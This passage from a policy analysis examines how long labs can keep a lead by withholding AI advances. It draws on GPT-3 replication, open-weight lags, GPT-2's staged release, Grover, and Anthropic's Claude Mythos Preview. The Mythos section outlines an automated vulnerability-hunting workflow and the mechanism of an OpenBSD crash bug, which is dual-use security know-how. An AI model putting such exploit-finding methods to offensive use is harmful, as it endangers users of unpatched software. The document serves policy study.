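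Cottier also estimated how much difference each part of a publication made. One of the followers was EleutherAI, whose volunteers set out to copy GPT-3. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

| Part of GPT-3 | Published by OpenAI? | Cottier's estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for the training run | Yes | Saved EleutherAI two weeks (0 to 6 weeks) |
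| Training code | No | Would have saved EleutherAI two months (1 to 6 months) and Meta two weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Dataset and the code to prepare it | No | Would have saved EleutherAI four weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
| The result itself | Yes | If unpublished, six months (1 to 18 months) before another group found it |

The code would have helped EleutherAI more than it would have helped Meta, because EleutherAI's contributors were mostly part-time and had less experience. They worked on their code for over a year, while Meta's project log covers about 11 weeks.

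These estimates are one researcher's judgements about what would have happened, and the ranges are wide. Even so, code accounts for only about two weeks of the 23 months that Meta's replication took to appear, while money and skill account for much more. If a jump comes from scale, withholding the weights therefore protects it much better than withholding the code, because the money was spent on producing the weights.

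According to Cottier, though, the richest rivals, DeepMind and Google, already had the money, chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. They did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models improve until they read OpenAI's papers.

### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

GPT-3's two-year lag no longer applies. Several companies, many of them Chinese, train large models and publish the weights, so researchers can measure how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed ones.

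Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in October 2025 an average lag of three months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a longer lag on tests whose questions are secret. Followers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, in which case estimates based on those tests understate the lag.

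Government testers at AISI measured models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and with simulated attacks on company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one about seven months older on the long attack. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model released in December 2025 in overall ability and to one released in February 2026 in hacking.

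| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, secret tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
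| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Open models' lag behind closed models is not shrinking steadily. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that open models matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. *How far behind are open models?* places the smallest gap around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model's lead on a public leaderboard grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

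These figures could understate or overstate how long a lab would keep its lead by withholding a jump. The leading labs had announced most of these closed models and sold access to them, so followers could study them and train on their answers. A lab that withheld access too might keep its lead for longer. But the figures show only when the public could download an equal model, and a rival company could have built one privately before then.

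An average lag is also a poor guide to how long others would take to match a particular jump. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps of April 2026 as quickly. The evidence since then is mixed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. On Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that lag is counted from August, GLM-5.3 was still at a pre-April level.

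Followers can withhold too. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed releasing the weights while it finished safety work. But by mid-October Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. A leader's restriction loses most of its effect once one follower matches the result and publishes it.

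### How falling costs shorten the lead

A jump in ability that only one company can afford today is one that many will be able to afford later. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to cheaper computing and to algorithms that need less of it. They model two consequences. The access effect is that more groups can afford a given level of ability. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead even as others match their old results.

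The access effect limits how long a withheld result can stay out of reach. Suppose that a training run costs C today, and that the cost of getting the same result falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C ÷ gᵗ. A group with budget B can afford it when that equals B, which gives:

**t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)**

If g is 4, the cost of a $100 million run falls to $1 million in ln(100) ÷ ln(4), or about 3.3 years. The older figures that Pilz and colleagues cite imply a g of about 3.6. In those figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years (a factor of 1.4 a year), and the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months (a factor of 2.5 a year).

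More recent estimates for language models are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If chips still improve at the old rate, g is about 14. The table applies the same adjustment to other values.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | g, with cheaper chips | $100 million falls to $10 million | $100 million falls to $1 million |
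|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.8 | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3× | 4.2 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 10× | 14 | 10 months | 21 months |
| 50× | 71 | 6.5 months | 13 months |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and got a factor of 16 to 60 per year. A commenter thought this was too high for catch-up progress, but that the older estimate of 3 was too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* casts doubt on whether there is a steady exponential trend at all, partly because many savings come from tuning a particular setup and soon reach a limit.

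The $10 million column matters most for secrecy, because one follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can publish the weights for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a gap of roughly that size, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. At Epoch AI's best guess for g, a tenfold gap closes in ten months, which is somewhat longer than most measured lags. Followers' growing budgets could explain part of the difference. If the follower's budget, B, doubles every year, g in the formula becomes 2g and the wait falls to about eight months.

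Leading AI developers are also spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending makes the next jump harder to copy, but copying the last one still gets cheaper.

The formula may underestimate how long a withheld jump would last, because it assumes that followers benefit from every improvement. A secret algorithm saves computing only for the lab that has it. Some improvements also save more in larger runs. For instance, the design behind today's language models needed 6.3 times less computing than an older one in a very small experiment, and 26 times less in an experiment 30 times larger. A group with a small budget would therefore gain less than the average value of g suggests.

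Using a model is much cheaper than training one. Cottier estimated that someone with the weights of BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, could generate 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models within a year. Once one developer replicates a model and publishes the weights, others can misuse it without paying to train their own.

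### What an announcement gives away

A lab can withhold the weights and still help its rivals by announcing the result. Suppose a rival would have to spend $50 million to try an approach that would be worth $150 million if it worked. If the rival thinks it has a 20% chance, the attempt is worth $30 million on average, so the rival does not try. If another lab then announces that the approach works, without revealing the method, and the rival's estimate rises to 80%, the attempt is worth $120 million on average and the rival goes ahead.

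In Cottier's case studies, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of similar models more than any other factor, including donated computing and free software tools. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record, and gives later examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing.

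Announcing a jump that comes from scale alone probably reveals less now than it did in 2020, because every large developer already expects bigger training runs to produce better models and has investors who expect it too. Announcing an unexpected algorithm can reveal more, because rivals may not have thought the result possible. Once they know it is, they can search for a method that fits their existing budget.

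Complete silence can gain more time, but it also leaves defenders unprepared. Ovadya and Whittlestone call research an attention hazard if it draws people's attention to a harmful use they had not considered. They also point out that telephone companies may not make phone numbers harder to fake until the public is worried about cloned voices. A lab could privately warn the government and the most exposed companies, though each recipient makes a leak more likely.

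Selling access to a strong model also helps followers, who can collect its answers and train their own models on them, a practice usually called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this could reduce the computing a follower needs severalfold, though not by the full factor of ten. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was trained this way. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios.

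A lab can therefore choose how long to delay others by choosing what to withhold. If it withholds only the weights, current lags suggest that the public will have an equal model in about four to ten months. Withholding the code and data of a scaled-up model might add weeks. Closing the interface would prevent distillation but also end the income from the model. Cottier estimated that keeping the result itself secret might have gained OpenAI about six months with GPT-3, with a range of 1 to 18. Short delays are easier to arrange. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published GPT-3's paper four months earlier and DeepMind could have published Gopher's nine months earlier, and judged that both delays slowed the spread of such models.

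### EleutherAI's objection

EleutherAI, which was trying to copy GPT-3, argued in a 2021 post that withholding such a model stops the wrong people. It claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper revealed how simple the model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible", it wrote. OpenAI had expected a lead of about six months at best, and by then several well-funded groups had announced their own large models.

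EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. On this view, withholding mainly hurts people without money, especially safety researchers. They need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and they need large models because some abilities appear only at scale. GPT-3 had existed for a year without a catastrophe, so EleutherAI thought researchers should study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived. It compared language models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with instead of banning.

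The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about who does the harm. EleutherAI gave no data for the 99% figure. If the main danger is a rich government, withholding a model only delays the harm by the months that government needs to train its own. But many criminals could never pay for a large training run and could easily download the result. Withholding works against them until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Attackers do use what is freely available. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government in 2026, though it is unknown whether those attackers could have built their own.

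EleutherAI also underestimated the difficulty of building a model like GPT-3. It wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could do it, just about anyone could. Its volunteers did not reach GPT-3's size, and outsiders had to wait until May 2022 for an equal model. Building the best model has since become far more expensive.

However, EleutherAI was right that well-funded groups would follow. In August 2022, about 27 months after GPT-3's publication, Tsinghua University and a Chinese start-up called Zhipu AI announced GLM-130B, which Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3. The start-up, now called Z.ai, also made GLM-5.2, which was four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tests. A lab that withholds a jump today should therefore plan for a lead of months.

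Withholding weights does hinder safety research. AISI, which warns about open weights, also uses them for some of its safety work. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the weights only to responsible researchers, and Meta did something similar when it required researchers to apply for OPT-175B. Restricted access hinders research less than full withholding, but the developer then chooses who may study its model.

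EleutherAI's own record shows that openness also helps developers. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the group's first two years, when it released several models and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. Meta had already used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, while EleutherAI's work on how models function internally was still unpublished. Phang and colleagues also acknowledge that some research should not be public, and that a group working in the open cannot check every discussion for dangerous ideas.

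EleutherAI argued for releasing a model that would roughly match one announced a year earlier. But it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do. A rule that restricted only large jumps would probably have allowed the release EleutherAI supported, so its argument is stronger against closing the whole field than against withholding the largest advances.

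In 2026, people still disagreed over whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face has engineers who can use a new model during an attack, but a hospital with a small computer staff depends on suppliers to find and repair flaws. The hospital therefore gains more from a few months' delay than from being able to download the model.

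## Two models held back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the lags that researchers have measured concern models that companies were already selling. Two decisions come closer to what the proposal describes, because in each a company announced a large advance and withheld the model on safety grounds. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies still published a great deal. OpenAI described GPT-2's method in a paper, and Anthropic issued a 244-page account of Mythos Preview's abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a document without selling access to the model. Both cases therefore provide more evidence about releasing models than about publishing papers.

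### A familiar design made larger

GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, with about ten times as many parameters (weights). *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes a largely hostile reaction from academics, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to create hype. Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the techniques behind GPT-2. He agreed that it contained no major algorithmic advance but thought the academics had missed the point, because showing that a problem can be solved is often harder than the engineering.

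Zelikman argued in The Gradient that GPT-2 was still a step forward because of its large gain on LAMBADA, where its perplexity was 8.6, compared with 136 for the Universal Transformer, another recent design. The gain on WikiText-103 was much smaller, and 2% to 9% of that test's text overlapped with GPT-2's training data. Zelikman thought the result worth publishing partly because the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

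GPT-2 was a jump that came from scale, the kind of advance the proposal would restrict first. The number of months of progress it represented is unknown, because Zelikman's figures compare GPT-2 with earlier records and don't show a trend over time.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, pausing between releases. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, the pauses gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside research groups studied the full-size model before the public could download it.

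| Parameters | Released | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not given |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey. Roughly doubling the model from 355 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, but doubling it again added only 0.19, and OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Staged release had split one jump into several small steps, so OpenAI was judging the full model by how much it added to the second-largest version, which was already public. This creates the slow drip problem, because a developer that compares each version only with the last can eventually release anything.

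In an earlier and more worrying Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the test measured what a human and the model could do together. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that these models could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but by November it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Monitoring online discussion is a reasonable way to find amateurs, but it would probably miss a government's propaganda office.

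The detection results were the least reassuring for defenders. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The gap matters because most text is written by people. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be wrong.

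OpenAI also found that detectors became more accurate and robust when researchers trained them on the output of larger models. Defenders therefore needed text from the model that OpenAI was withholding. The company published samples from its larger models in spring 2019, an easy way to help defenders without releasing the weights.

### Whether OpenAI should have withheld it

Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, opposed the decision. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little harm to a public that knows about it. Zhang concluded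 that the best defence against GPT-2 was to make it as widely known as possible.

Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's showcase story, about English-speaking unicorns, gave the animals a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang would have accepted a short delay between releasing the paper and releasing the code for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, if the developer named a release date in advance.

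Zelikman's main fear was astroturfing, or faking widespread public support. Someone had already flooded the US telecommunications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, and people detected the campaign because the comments were almost identical. GPT-2 could have written each one differently. Public awareness helps less here than with photographs, because readers who know that many comments are fake still can't tell which ones, and may distrust them all. The remedies Zelikman considered, such as verifying every user's identity, would change the internet a good deal.

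Zelikman has the better argument on this point, but it doesn't show that withholding the weights would help. Zelikman expected a copy to appear within months, and conceded that the governments and large companies that had the most to gain from such a model could easily pay for their own.

Howard estimated how much they would have to pay. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors in a month. Howard assumed that ten times the parameters would require ten times the processors, and that better methods would offset any extra training. Renting ten servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost about $50,000 for a month, and failed attempts might double that. A more patient group could buy eight processors and finish in ten months for about $20,000.

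A barrier of $100,000 would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, which Howard welcomed. He compared an unannounced release to a zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw before anyone can fix it. But the barrier would stop small organisations from building defences, and it would not stop a foreign power trying to sway an election. Howard ended undecided. His figures suggest that withholding GPT-2 could work only against people with little money, and only briefly.

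### The people who copied it

Connor Leahy, a student, soon announced a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. It had taken about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800, plus chips that Google lent to researchers for free. Leahy planned to release it on 1 July 2019, but first published a long defence of the plan and asked critics to find mistakes in it. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change Leahy's mind, but a later one with Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did. Leahy was persuaded that holding the model back would set a useful precedent, because someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be used to delaying a release when a colleague was worried.

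Leahy's copy was weaker than the smallest official GPT-2, so withholding it did not directly protect anyone. But the episode showed how one dissenter could undo everyone else's caution, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. It also showed that Howard's calculation left out skill, since Leahy matched GPT-2's size but not its ability.

More experienced groups did replicate GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them, but no one had released a full-size version. Hugging Face declined to release the large model, and the start-up AI21 Labs chose to release only a version of its own text generator that was no bigger than models already public. The chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding.

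Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, of Brown University, released a full-size replication, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* also discusses. OpenAI still waited until November to release the original. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give researchers a complete example of a staged release. The last two months or so of the delay therefore served as a demonstration and withheld very little.

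The public had waited about six months for a full-size copy, somewhat longer than Howard expected. Part of the delay was technical, but several groups could have published sooner and chose not to. A restriction can therefore last longer than rivals need to replicate the model if they respect it, but it ends when the least cautious of them decides to publish.

### Grover's middle course

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that could write fake news and recognise it. They published the code and the smaller models, and gave the weights of the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Rowan Zellers explained the decision in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient.

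Zellers thought the danger was limited. Grover could detect its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, and GPT-2's with 96%, although it had never trained on them. A propagandist would still need people to keep the text on message. Withholding the model would also achieve little, because the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train and a serious attacker would build something bigger. Defenders needed the strongest available generator to practise against, especially since Grover made a very good detector after some further training.

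The accuracy figures are reassuring only where someone runs a detector, and at 92% to 97% accuracy, false alarms would be a serious problem. Human readers were easier to fool. OpenAI cites the Grover team's own research, which showed that the model's propaganda could seem more plausible than human-written propaganda. Zellers's argument about defenders is stronger, and OpenAI's experience with detectors supports it. But the argument justifies giving weights to researchers, as the Grover team did with its largest model, and doesn't require giving them to everyone. Zellers was unhappy with this arrangement too, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules by itself.

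### What Mythos Preview could do

Seven years later Anthropic withheld a general-purpose model because of its skill in computer security. In that field, a vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw, for instance to take control of someone's computer.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and told the model to look for a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and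 important.

Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. In one case, it would delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new one to the deleted entry. This happens only if one number is both lower than the gap and higher than everything the receiver has already reported, which is possible because these numbers wrap around, like the mileage counter in an old car. An attacker can meet both conditions by sending a number about 2³¹ away from the real range, which crashes the computer. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen other problems cost less than $20,000 in total.

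The model could also write exploits for people who didn't know how to write them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit one evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern across leading models. This makes a rule about papers hard to apply, because Anthropic had no separate hacking technique to leave out. A rival could develop the same ability just by building a better general model.

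Anthropic kept the flaws themselves secret because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that anyone can compute from a document but nobody can turn back into the document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, readers can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had the finding in April. Researchers can use the same method to prove priority while withholding a result, which removes one of the usual reasons to publish quickly.

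### How far ahead it was

Researchers compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its predecessor, on several tests. Carlini and colleagues had both models write exploits for Firefox and attack about a thousand open-source projects. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a test that university researchers built from 898 known flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders.

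| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of a program, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |

The improvement is about ninetyfold in the first row and less than one and a half times in the last. The gap is partly because an exploit works only if every step does. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 90% a step, it succeeds in 35%. A moderate improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability when a test counts only finished exploits, and an attacker also needs a finished exploit.

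Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. A rule restricting models six months or more ahead of the trend would have covered it on the central estimate, but the interval includes values below that threshold.

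Mythos Preview hardly looks like a jump on another test. Cheng and colleagues had models steal simulated money through flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But the amount stolen by Anthropic's recent models had been doubling every 0.7 months, and at that pace a 75% lead amounts to less than three weeks of progress. The true lead may be larger, because the test had only 12 contracts and Mythos Preview broke into all of them.

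The evidence is also weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI notes that these organisations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for much of the computing, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools before they received Mythos Preview's results. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

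Anthropic had none of the figures measured in months when it made its decision. Cheng and colleagues say that no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough for the model in April, and ExploitGym appeared afterwards. Epoch AI published its estimate on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

### Access, and how soon others caught up

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

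Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI also restricted a model, choosing tiered access for GPT-5.4-Cyber, and that both companies gave classified briefings to congressional staff. But OpenAI then put its next general model, GPT-5.5, on open sale. AISI tested it and found it comparable to Mythos Preview, as Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, added that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user.

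Taken together, the test results suggest that by the end of April OpenAI was selling a model about as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but not as good at exploiting them. If the two models had been equal, Anthropic's restriction would have lost most of its point within a month. Some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI adds that several of the early tests were too easy to separate the models, and puts GPT-5.5 only about three months ahead of the trend.

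In late May and early June, Anthropic still predicted that similar models would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries and said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic said its safeguards were now strong enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the new model, Claude Fable 5, went on general sale on 9 June, though the US government soon directed the company to suspend access.

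Unlike Mythos Preview, Fable 5 sent high-risk requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Nine weeks after the first announcement, the public could therefore use a model of this class for most purposes, but its hacking ability remained restricted if the safeguards worked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, under the name Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) found no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5, but in October Anthropic opened three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

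### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. These organisations were repairing their own code and had staff to do it.

The work was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects and published figures for each stage.

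| Serious flaws in open-source software, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate of how many it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and serious, among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

After six weeks, maintainers had fixed 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. That count is probably low, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers had had little time to act on many of the reports. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and the company had not yet reported most of what the model had found. Finding flaws had become far quicker than fixing them, so a longer head start would help only if someone also paid for more people to do repairs.

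Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. For a flaw that it reported on the day of the announcement, this period would end on 20 August, ten weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. Attackers can also use the fixes to develop attacks, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows. Users who are slow to install updates may therefore be at greater risk after a flaw is fixed than before it was found.

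### Comparing the two delays

The time that each company gained depends on what one counts.

| Time from the announcement until… | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| another developer had a comparable model | under 6 months | about 3 weeks for finding flaws, longer for exploiting them |
| anyone could download one | about 6 months | at least 4 months |
| the developer opened its own model to everyone | 9 months, with weights | 9 weeks, for a successor with safeguards |

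The second row for Mythos Preview relies on the hacking index on which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 still scored below April's closed models in August 2026. This suggests that keeping the weights private gained more time than restricting who could use the model.

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI did. OpenAI had some impressive samples and a plausible account of how propagandists might use them, and it did most of its research on misuse after the decision. Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely used programs. It hired outside experts to check 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them the experts agreed exactly with the model's rating of the flaw's severity. AISI also tested the model independently. Both companies stood to gain from the publicity, so evidence that outsiders could check mattered a great deal.

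Delay is easier to justify when defenders already know how they would use the time, and the two cases also differed in this respect. With Mythos Preview, a developer who learns of a software flaw can remove it from every updated copy. During GPT-2's delay, defenders had no comparable fix for readers' willingness to believe fluent text, and the detectors that researchers built never reached the accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary.

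No one can say how much harm either delay prevented. OpenAI found no serious misuse of GPT-2, which might mean that the model was harmless, that the staged release worked, or that the misuse went unnoticed. The closest thing to a test came in the months before OpenAI released the full-size model, when Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of it was already public. In November, OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. That slightly favours the view that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, although few would-be propagandists may have heard of the copy.

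GPT-5.5's public launch did not lead to a catastrophe, and sceptics cite this against the decision to withhold Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits, OpenAI kept its weights private, and defenders had already started repairs. It is also unclear how much of the repair work depended on the withheld model. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. To separate the value of the head start from that of the money, someone would have had to give similar software projects the same budget and staff, with Mythos Preview for half of them and the best public model for the rest.

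## Competing criteria for what to restrict

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model could break into widely used software. Nobody had yet worked out how many months ahead of the trend the model was, so the company must have used a different criterion. A conference, company or regulator could choose among at least six criteria, which the table states as rules.

| Criterion | Rule |
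|---|---|
| Size of the jump | Restrict a result that is more than a set number of months ahead of the trend. |
| Absolute danger | Restrict a result that would let someone cause more than a set amount of harm, however small the advance. |
| Offence-defence balance | Restrict a result if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. |
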